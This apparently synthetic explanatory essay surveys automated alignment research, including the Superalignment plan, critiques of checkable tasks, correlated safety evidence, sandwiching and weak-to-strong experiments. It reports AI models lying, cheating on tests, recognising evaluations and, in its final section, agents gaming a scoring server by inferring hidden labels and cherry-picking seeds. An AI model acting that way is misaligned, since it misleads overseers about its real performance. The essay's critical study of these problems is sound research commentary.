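# Easily Verified Tasks in Demonstrations of AI-Assisted Alignment Research

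## The plan to hand alignment research to AI, and why demonstrations need known answers

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Developers today rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers like those rated highly. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad, and nobody yet knows how to supervise a system much more capable than its raters.

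One proposed solution is to have AI do the alignment research. Developers have published demonstrations meant to support this idea, in which AI systems look for bugs, audit other models or invent training methods. Many of these use tasks whose right answer the experimenters already know. Critics doubt that success on such tasks is good evidence about the parts of alignment research where nobody knows the answer.

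### The plan and its short history

The plan is to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as human specialists, check that people can trust it, and then let it work out how to align systems stronger than itself. Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a version on 29 March 2022 in "A minimal viable product for alignment", an essay on Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Leike thought that humans might be unable to find a full solution to alignment unaided, but might be able to build a system that speeds up the search. Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts.

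OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and gave itself four years. It planned to develop a training method that scales, validate the resulting model, and stress-test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the team's techniques catch them. In the stress test, as in many later demonstrations, the experimenters introduce the fault themselves, so they know what the detector should find.

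"Human-level" had a fairly practical meaning. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described an automated system that would take over as many of his team's alignment tasks as possible.

By the summer of 2024, Leike had left OpenAI. In a conference talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) gave the main reason for thinking the plan feasible, which is that judging alignment research should be easier than producing it, so people could supervise an AI researcher somewhat better than themselves. That researcher would then help make its successors more aligned. It would only have to be aligned enough for people to trust its work. But Leike also said that alignment research often has no ground truth, meaning no known right answer against which to score an output, and he called what counts as good alignment research "a really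 difficult question".

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who worry about the plan, give the most explicit version of it in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They describe a sequence of AI agents. Agent N and human researchers study how to align Agent N+1 and finish with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely Agent N+1 is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies how to align Agent N+2. Humans hand over more of the work at each round. The initial agent has to be trustworthy, because one that secretly pursued its own goals could sabotage everything after it. The steps between agents also have to be small enough that each agent can do the research needed to align the next.

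In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that the automated researcher was "in sight". His evidence was the work that Anthropic's model Claude had taken over during 2025. Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, which people had mostly written by hand at the start of that year. It ran standard workflows, such as evaluations and fine-tuning, mostly by itself, and did most of the reading of model transcripts. Since Sonnet 3.7, it had also passed the brainstorming interview that the alignment team gives to researchers. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

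This is a developer's own account, and it mostly records work moving from people to AI. It contains no figure for how often Claude's research conclusions turn out to be right, and such a figure is much harder to obtain.

### Why a success rate needs a known answer

Suppose a developer wants to report that its AI system finds 70% of the bugs in a codebase. Counting the bugs it found is easy, provided somebody can confirm that they are bugs. But the percentage also depends on how many bugs the system missed, and nobody can count those without knowing which bugs the code contains.

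A human judge can stand in for the known answer, at a price. Let *p* be the share of the AI's outputs that are right, *a* the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts by mistake. The success rate that the developer measures is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If half of the outputs are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the measured rate is 65%. If the wrong outputs then become more convincing and the judge accepts 80% of them, the measured rate rises to 85%, even though the AI is still right only half the time. An experimenter could correct for this by estimating *a* and *b*, but that requires a set of outputs already known to be right or wrong.

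The critics also need tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues end their paper with a list of follow-up experiments and note that most of them need a stand-in task "where the ground truth is known". So using known answers doesn't in itself show that a developer was looking for easy wins.

Experimenters get their ground truth from withheld labels, planted flaws, benchmarks and expert judgement. Withheld labels are answers that are already known but hidden from whoever is being tested. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used them in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The team removed every label from the agents' workspaces. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which held the answers and returned a score. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that finished research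 can serve the same purpose if the results came out too late to be in a model's training data.

Planted flaws work like the dummy weapon that an inspector hides in a suitcase to test airport screeners. Leike, who calls them "tampers", described an experiment at OpenAI in which people inserted bugs into a chatbot's answers to coding questions and recorded each one. The experimenter need not know how good the original answer was, because the tampered copy is very probably worse, which gives a pair with a known ranking. Leike cautioned that a great deal depends on which flaws the experimenters plant, and that natural-looking ones are hard to make. Someone who is good at spotting planted flaws may not be as good at spotting natural ones.

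A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, much like the theory test for a driving licence. Every candidate faces the same kind of question under the same marking scheme, so scores can be compared across candidates and over time. The right answer is whatever the test's makers wrote into the scheme. A model's score on an honesty benchmark is therefore the rate at which it met the makers' criteria for honesty in the situations they thought to include.

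Where no answer key exists, an experimenter can pay experts to provide one. Alignment researchers do this when they compare the judgements of ordinary participants with labels from people who know the subject better. Leike calls this "sandwiching" and expects it to stop working eventually, because there will be nobody more knowledgeable left to hire. Expert judgement is also closer to opinion than other sources of answers are, since the quality of a verdict on a research proposal, unlike the answer to a sum, depends on who gives it.

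### Crisp, fuzzy and checkable tasks

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from Leike's November 2024 essay "Crisp and fuzzy tasks". Bowkis and colleagues follow it in placing research tasks on a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on which answers are correct. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Leike had already used the contrast some months earlier in his 2024 talk, where he spoke of "fuzzy tasks that might not have one crisp, correct answer". His examples were judging which of two chatbot replies is better and whether a human came to harm during an AI agent's long series of actions.

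Fuzzy tasks can be easy. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower class of fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, because people make systematic errors when judging them.

A checkable task, finally, is one whose success an experimenter can score reliably and with little effort against ground truth. Most checkable tasks are crisp, but some are not, and some crisp tasks are uncheckable in practice. For example, a question may have a definite answer that only an enormous training run would reveal. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues against treating "hard to verify" as one natural category. A reader replied that AI will probably take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other kinds.

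The opposite case, a fuzzy question with easily checked answers, matters more for the demonstrations. One of Leike's examples of a fuzzy question is which of two chatbot replies is better. Wen and colleagues had their agents improve methods for answering that question, using public datasets of such comparisons. The agents' work was perfectly checkable because the datasets came with stored preferences. It is easy to tell whether a prediction matches the stored preference, but whether that preference picked out the better reply is still a fuzzy question. An experimenter can nearly always make a fuzzy question checkable this way, by treating somebody's answer as correct and scoring agreement with it, but the meaning of the score then depends on how good that answer was.

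In his January 2026 essay, Leike calls automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" and reports that his team made little headway on tasks of that kind, even though much of its 2025 research on AI-assisted supervision focused on them. He does not think this makes the plan unworkable, partly because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment, and partly because he estimates that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. However, those decisions could still have a large effect on whether the research is right, which his estimate does not measure.

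### Two claims inside one objection

The complaint that these demonstrations use easy-to-score tasks usually runs together two claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that published demonstrations favour checkable tasks. A reader can test this by checking where the known answer in each demonstration came from. Some developers concede the point about their own work. Wen and colleagues, for example, write that their problem can be graded by its outcome "unlike most of today's alignment research". But a record that favours checkable tasks would not by itself show bad faith or bad science, because a task without ground truth yields no trustworthy success rate, and experiments with numerical results are easier to publish.

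The other claim is that success on checkable tasks is weak evidence of success on tasks that are hard to check. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin (2026) lists this among the disagreements about automated alignment. He asks to what extent research that looks good on measurable goals also advances goals that are hard to measure.

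Either claim can be true while the other is false. Medical licensing exams consist almost entirely of questions with settled answers, so a critic who says they leave out bedside judgement is right, but the scores may still be informative if people who do well on the exams also tend to judge well at the bedside. Conversely, if half of all alignment demonstrations used open-ended problems with no answer key, the claim about the record would be false, but success on the checkable half might still reveal nothing about the open-ended half. Helen Toner draws a similar distinction for AI progress in general in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asking separately in which fields beyond mathematics and coding a computer can grade the answers, and how far skill gained in automatically graded fields carries over to other fields.

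Even if an AI's success on checkable tasks doesn't predict success on hard ones, its checkable work may make the hard ones easier. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), distinguishes empirical alignment research from conceptual research, where people test ideas mainly by thinking hard about them, a test he regards as weak. He still expects automated empirical researchers to help a great deal with the conceptual part, because they could do a huge amount of work on testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI output.

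The claim about inference is much harder to test than the other. A direct test would compare the same AI systems' performance on checkable tasks and on hard ones, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this can't be done when nobody can evaluate performance on the hard tasks. Their substitutes for such tasks are tasks that an expert can judge but a layperson cannot, and research problems that humans have already solved. Both have known answers, so a sceptic can still ask whether success on them carries over to problems that no human has solved.

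## Which parts of alignment research cannot be checked against an answer

Bowkis and colleagues make the most detailed case that some of the most important work in alignment has no known answer to check it against. They focus on a failure that nobody notices, in which the AI agents have no hidden agenda, their research looks convincing and people check it, but the overall safety assessment is still far too optimistic. They set aside two more familiar failures. The AI researchers might sabotage the work, or they and their human colleagues might find no solution and know that they had failed.

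This could happen because the assessment depends on tasks that are hard to supervise. The paper identifies three: working out what a test result implies about real alignment, combining evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason, and deciding what to study.

### What a test result says about alignment

Directly measuring whether a very capable AI system is aligned would require giving it a real opportunity to do serious harm and seeing whether it did. Researchers use alignment proxies instead. They test a model's honesty, train a model to misbehave and check whether a method detects the misbehavior, or build a probe (a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity). Each of these produces a score, but there is no answer key for judging what the score implies about a different system in a different situation.

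Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a judge who must decide how much weight to give an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model when assessing whether the next agent is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own). If the judge overrates the experiment, the mistake can invalidate any safety assessment that cites it.

Holden Karnofsky described this gap in an earlier essay for a general audience, *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research, where crash tests give engineers a fairly good idea of what happens in a real crash, and a missed problem usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. He gave four reasons why a good test result is less reassuring for an AI system.

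Some alignment research cannot be checked against an answer because a system may learn to hide its bad behaviour. Suppose researchers change the training and then notice fewer deceptive acts. The system may have become less deceptive, better at deception, or better at telling when it would get caught, and the researchers would see the same drop in each case. Karnofsky called this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping for years. Another reason is that a system may behave well only while people have power over it, much as King Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave up the throne. Researchers have no clean way to test how the system would behave once they lost that power. Karnofsky's last two reasons are that the systems of the time were too weak to show the kind of deception researchers wanted to examine, and that systems far beyond human ability might defeat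 methods that had worked on human-level ones.

The complaint about weak systems is now the most out of date, as Karnofsky expected. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports a high rate of deception in OpenAI's o1, frequent lying in its o3, and a tendency to cheat on test cases in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, so researchers now have examples to study. The Lance Armstrong problem has become a practical one. Anthropic's models misbehaved less and less in automated audits over the course of 2025, but there were also early signs that models could tell when they were being tested. The company found a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of evaluations and removed it, and the finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike's "best guess" is that awareness of testing has a minor effect compared with the real improvement. This seems a sensible reading of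 decent evidence, but it is also the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues, since Leike has no answer key that would reveal a wrong guess.

Better testing can reduce the problem. A verification engineer who commented on the LessWrong summary of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues pointed out that people who test AI-controlled machines have long faced a similar problem in deciding whether they have tested enough. They make this measurable by defining the situations that matter, tracking how many of them the tests have covered, and continuing to search for kinds of situation they forgot. The engineer conceded that good coverage doesn't show whether the proxy is relevant to alignment, and said the hardest part of the problem is cases where a system behaves differently because somebody is measuring it.

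### Evidence that can all be wrong together

An overall safety assessment would probably draw on many studies. If their errors were independent, the studies would be easy to combine, and many mediocre ones would add up to a very strong case. Combining them is harder when the errors are correlated, meaning that if one study is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

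0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 (ten times) = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Now suppose that all ten studies rest on a single assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and that they all fail if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong is now at least 5%, about 500 million times higher than before. Yet each study, taken alone, can still have a 10% chance of being wrong, so a reviewer who only estimated the reliability of each study would see no difference between the two cases. More studies wouldn't help either. A hundred of them built on the same assumption would leave the figure at 5% or above.

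If all ten studies are wrong, the developer has learned nothing about whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the developer initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was scheming, that every study clears a harmless model, and that a study clears a scheming model only if the study is wrong. After ten clean results, that chance should fall to about one in forty billion if the errors are independent, but only to about 1.2% if the studies share the assumption. A developer might reasonably refuse to deploy a powerful system with a 1.2% chance of scheming.

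Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which ten papers all assume the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. The papers may be careful and correct given that assumption but still offer little protection if it is false. Bowkis and colleagues attribute such correlations to agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, and common methods and concepts.

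It is easy to spot that two papers depend on the same measuring technique, but other dependencies are harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. For example, when someone tosses two fair coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are three facts. Any two of these are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Dependencies can also change when the papers themselves do not. Suppose that several papers assume a model cannot deliberately steer its own training. If the next model learns to do so, those papers all fail together.

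Another commenter on the LessWrong summary compared this to the formulas that banks used to price bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts estimated the correlations from a period when house prices only rose. Each model was correct for that period, but the overall position was disastrous when prices fell. The commenter doubted that a cleverer way of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody had a reason to question the assumptions under which they had collected it.

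One partial remedy is to rest an assessment on a few key studies. This would make the dependencies easier to trace, but somebody has to choose the studies, and if an AI agent chooses them, the developer is trusting the agent's judgement instead. Safety engineers have also proposed drawing networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on which, but these can only include dependencies somebody has thought of. Mixing kinds of evidence may help more. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the June 2026 announcement of a non-profit research organisation whose founders include Irving and Pfau, sets out a plan to alternate between mathematical theory and experiment, so that each can screen out false progress that the other lets through. This helps to the extent that bad theorems and bad experiments tend to fail for different reasons.

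### Deciding what to study

Bowkis and colleagues mention steering research only in a footnote, though it may be the hardest of these tasks to check. Steering means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole body of work is broad enough. A mistake in these judgments may leave reviewers no false result to find, because every completed study can be correct even if nobody ran the study that would have exposed the danger.

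The founders of Resolution write that knowing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run takes judgement, which people acquire through long experience and mentorship. They think current models have less of this judgement than the best human researchers. They also believe that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. The founders hope to raise $100–150 million to pursue other approaches, so they have an interest in saying this. But if a company's researchers said their range of approaches was about right, it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle the disagreement before we saw how the technology turned out.

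Expert opinion is a poor substitute for an answer here. Carlsmith observes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a developer training a model on examples of good research taste would have to decide whose taste to use.

Leike does suggest collecting such examples, and he offers some ways to work without taste. Models could try a great many ideas, including ones a person with better taste would skip, and then filter the findings. They could also replicate the most interesting results many times. Cheap labour makes it practical to try everything, which works well where bad ideas visibly fail. Replication gets rid of flukes, but it does much less about a blind spot that every copy of the model shares, since that would affect every replication.

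### Why reviewers may miss an AI's mistakes

Human researchers make all of these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues claim that the errors will be harder to find when AI does the research, mainly because developers train models on human feedback. Training discourages the mistakes that a human judge notices and leaves alone or even strengthens the ones the judge overlooks, so the mistakes that survive are the ones people tend to miss. In the earlier formula for a measured success rate, this pressure raises *b*, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts. Human researchers also want approval, but they haven't been directly optimized on a reviewer's scores.

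AI agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. In the authors' example, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name and learn that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. The mistake is trivial to fix if somebody looks at the file names. The authors add that models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognize a test from clues that a human reviewer would never check.

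Carlsmith points out that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. A reviewer of an AI's work would then have to rely more on the output itself, which training has made persuasive.

Shared weights and the volume of research make the problem worse. A thousand copies of one agent have the same weights, while separate human teams differ in education and habits. Agents can also produce far more papers than people, which means more errors, more hidden links between studies, and less time for each review. At present, humans usually define the measure of success and agents try to improve their score on it, as in the project by Wen and colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually invent their own measures, and a flaw in one would affect every study that relied on it. Later still,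 the argument that a superhuman system is safe might use concepts that no human can understand.

These are mostly arguments based on how training works. The paper also gives examples of current models overselling their work, but it does not compare how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written and human-written alignment research. It claims only that AI research *could* contain more errors after review than equivalent human research, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

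One commenter on LessWrong accepted most of the diagnosis but disputed the consequence. The commenter argued that people usually give less weight to work they delegate to someone they trust less. Researchers will know that AI-written papers contain some rubbish but not where it is, so they will change their beliefs only slightly. Millions of AI-written papers might then shift opinion about as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would be lost productivity, along with some overconfidence.

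This is a good objection, and it describes a much less frightening failure, in which the plan is slow and disappointing. But the discount has to apply to the studies as a group. Suppose a cautious reader of the ten studies doubles each one's chance of being wrong, from 10% to 20%, but still treats them as independent. The chance that all ten are wrong is then about one in ten million, still far below 5%. Extra caution about each paper does not correct the mistake of treating their errors as independent. The reader would have to distrust all ten together, and keep doing so while a company waited to release its next model.

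### Why trial and error may not come to the rescue

Science has recovered from many errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues conclude from such cases that a whole field can be wrong and that repeated testing often corrects the error, though more reliably in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Undetected errors in alignment research would matter much less if the field could rely on repeated testing to correct them.

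In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin explains that there is often a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A drug developer can give a new drug to patients and see who recovers, which is very informative but may kill them. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe but may provide little information about its effects on patients.

Research on making AI more capable gets fairly good feedback on both counts. It may be hard to judge in isolation whether a research idea is promising, but benchmarks eventually show whether it improves performance. Even a fuzzy task, such as writing a good document about company culture, might be scored by its eventual effect on profit. A failure costs the company money and perhaps leads to a lawsuit, but the company can try again. Griffin adds that this doesn't make the resulting systems safe. He claims only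 that the feedback itself doesn't create the danger.

The direct experiment for alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training, but the catastrophe might leave nobody alive to do so. The safe alternatives are proxies, and Griffin distrusts the most obvious one, rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators. The culture document is fuzzy too, but people can safely judge it by its consequences, so fuzziness alone isn't the obstacle.

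Griffin says that alignment *might* lack such feedback, and sees whether researchers can find tasks that provide it as a central question for the whole plan. Researchers already have some feedback for today's models. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current systems is often easy to catch, because the models frequently state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A developer can release such a model, learn from its failures and train it again, but only as long as the failures stay visible and fairly mild.

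Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, though he grants that it is harder to judge than work that aims only to raise a number. He also notes that evaluation problems will slow the automation of capabilities research and other valuable work, so companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve them. But he cautions that a misjudged result may do less harm in those fields than in alignment, and that the solutions may arrive too late, after AI systems have begun to improve each other very quickly.

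### Pfau and Leike on judgement inside crisp tasks

In a comment on Leike's January 2026 essay, Pfau argued that a developer can't simply give the crisp tasks to AI and keep the fuzzy ones for people. When a model writes a new codebase, he said, it makes dozens of fuzzy decisions about how to structure the code so that people can read it, what to plot, and which patterns look interesting enough to report. Every long crisp task is full of such decisions. Nobody can separate them from the rest of the task to check them, and checking all of them would take too much work. The later paper makes the same point about automated red teaming, in which an agent that hunts for bad behaviour must also choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

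Pfau linked this to two other worries. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and a field that relies on one model, or a few closely related ones, loses much of that protection. He also expected the models' fuzzy judgement to get worse. For now, it rests on human examples, since people have produced plenty of clear explanations of proofs and clear graphs. As models move beyond what people can do, there will be fewer such examples, and the models' judgement will have to depend more on ratings of what people prefer.

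Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern. He expected a period in which AI would do more and more of the research while humans still evaluated the important results, giving them a chance to notice shared errors and instruct the models to avoid them. He thought that most of the countless small decisions "arguably don't matter that much". He conceded that getting models to perform better on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points. But he saw no need for judgement far beyond the human level, because developers could collect examples from alignment researchers and leave the later stages to the automated researcher. Pfau answered that models which had produced many papers' worth of work in a week might acquire good research taste that people couldn't understand. People would then have to let it guide the research anyway, or give up much of the speed.

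Leike is probably right that most of the decisions are harmless, but the few that aren't can still make a consequential error likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project involves 1,000 small decisions and only ten of them affect the conclusion. If the agent gets each of those ten wrong 10% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one consequential error is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Leike's plan looks very reasonable if a reviewer can tell which ten decisions matter, because checking them would take an afternoon. But if the ten look just like the other 990, the reviewer has to check all 1,000 or risk missing an error that changes the conclusion.

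Pfau would need to show that small decisions change research conclusions, that different agents tend to get them wrong in the same direction, and that competent reviewers miss the errors. Someone could start by giving many agents the same finished project with the conclusion removed and seeing how much their answers differ. His worry would be much weaker if the agents agreed on the right answer, and much stronger if they agreed on a wrong one. Leike would need to show that people can identify the consequential decisions before they know which ones went wrong, and that reviewers catch errors in those decisions at a known and high rate. He would also need some reason to think that this rate will hold as the volume of work grows and models get better at producing work that looks right.

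## Demonstrations on labelled datasets with the labels withheld

Experimenters can withhold a dataset's labels to imitate the situation that worries alignment researchers, in which the supervisor can't check the work. Someone outside the experiment can still use the labels to measure how well the supervision went.

### People supervising a model that knows more than they do

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic experiment that used sandwiching with human supervisors. Ajeya Cotra had proposed sandwiching for tasks on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. In her example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and medical experts assess the result only at the end.

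The experiment simplified the proposal by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using stored answers instead of experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, a reading test about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which is not enough time to read the story, so they had to rely on an assistant that often made mistakes.

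| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did about ten percentage points better than the model alone. They learned to trust it on single facts and distrust its long chains of reasoning. They also learned to restart the conversation and ask again, and to demand a quotation from the story. But they accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When the combined vote on an MMLU question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

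The study was small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best participant from each group because those two outscored the model without any help. Dropping them follows from the design, which requires supervisors who know less than the model, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help.

A more important departure was that participants saw the right answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues wanted them to learn which strategies worked. The answers probably didn't teach them much, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But the researchers acknowledge that showing the answers removed one of the main difficulties of supervising a more capable system, which is recognising without answers when a method has become reliable enough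 to use.

### Small models supervising large ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study by OpenAI's Superalignment team, used a small language model in place of human participants, who are slow and expensive. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels, which made it a passable but error-prone teacher, and had it label a fresh set of questions. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher, and called that copy's score the ceiling.

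A student that copied its teacher perfectly would copy the mistakes too. The hope is that the large model already has the relevant knowledge from reading vast amounts of text, and that the teacher's labels only need to show it which question to answer. To measure how far this works, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score).

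The weak score is the teacher's. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 64.6% right has a PGR of 4.6 / 20 = 0.23, and one that gets 79.4% right has a PGR of 19.4 / 20 = 0.97. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. Because PGR is a fraction of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, it doesn't show how large that gap is. If the teacher were at 78% and the ceiling at 80%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score, which could easily be luck, would change the PGR by 0.5.

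Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two replies people will prefer. On the language datasets, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, but passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped. On the reward-model data, students usually recovered only about 10%, which is discouraging because predicting human preferences is itself a step in aligning a chatbot.

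The study also measured the advantage of seeing the answers. During training, a student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to reproduce the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues tested stopping training at the best moment according to the correct labels, which they acknowledged was cheating. On the language datasets, this raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. It also raised the PGR by 10 points compared with stopping at the best moment according to the teacher's labels, a gain that a real supervisor without correct labels could not get.

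Withheld labels can also influence a result even if they aren't used in training, because researchers look at scores while deciding which methods to pursue. Burns and colleagues say they checked their methods against the correct labels many times. As a precaution, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets during development.

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that works on open models, repeated the experiment with smaller models that anyone can download. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room to do so, but none of the modifications they tried improved the results consistently. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers caution that the term may work better on larger models.

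### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave the search for better methods to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments and analysed the results without a prescribed workflow. They could request a PGR from the scoring server as often as they liked.

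The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Both are small by current standards, which kept each training run under two hours. Every question in the three datasets had two possible answers. The chat questions were about which of two replies people had preferred, the maths questions about whether a solution was correct, and the coding questions about whether a program was correct. Each dataset had one set of test questions like those in training and another that was harder or came from a different source. The agents developed their methods on the chat dataset, and the team held back the maths and coding datasets to test whether those methods worked elsewhere.

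Two members of the team had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat dataset, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Starting each agent in a different direction helped a great deal, even if the direction was vague, such as looking at the student's internal activity or reweighting the data. Without these hints, the nine agents, all copies of one model, soon settled on a few approaches. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that agents without hints still reached almost triple the human PGR, though this was well short of 0.97.

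The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is large, but the comparison is uneven. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents also had more time. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The study is convincing evidence that $18,000 of computing can beat a modest human effort on this problem, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an hour of an agent's research is better than an hour of a person's.

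Some of the agents' methods were real attempts at the problem. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, combined this with the untrained student's predictions, and trained the student on the resulting labels. It then used the trained student to improve the estimates and repeated the process. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones. It gave more weight to the teacher's labels where they agreed with that pattern, then adjusted the student until swapping the order of the two replies no longer changed its verdict.

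Wen and colleagues could still understand what the agents had done, and they say checking the methods took far less time than inventing them would have. This is encouraging for human supervision of automated researchers, at least while the methods are built from familiar parts.

### Raising the score without the teacher

The scoring server measured only whether the final predictions were right, and the agents found several ways to improve the predictions without learning anything from the teacher.

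Some agents used patterns in the data. On the maths dataset, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher and choose that answer. The coding dataset contained programs written by several language models, and an agent worked out which programs probably came from the same model and which models tended to be right. Other agents ran the programs on their own tests. Testing is a sensible way to check whether a program works, but it is useless for studying weak supervision.

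Other shortcuts exploited the scoring. Agents inferred a few hidden labels from how the score changed between submissions. One agent trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one that happened to score best, used it to train the next set, and repeated the process.

The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions solved the problem only when the limit was about ten or fewer over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks again. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated on maths and coding, and that such tricks do not invalidate the results.

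The disqualifications are reassuring, but they also show that the task was less clearly defined than its score. A computer could calculate the PGR, but a person had to read the method and decide, without an answer key, whether it counted as learning from the teacher. A crude trick, such as running the program, is easy to rule out once somebody sees it, but a subtler one, such as a weighting scheme that happens to match a quirk in the data collection, could look like a good idea.

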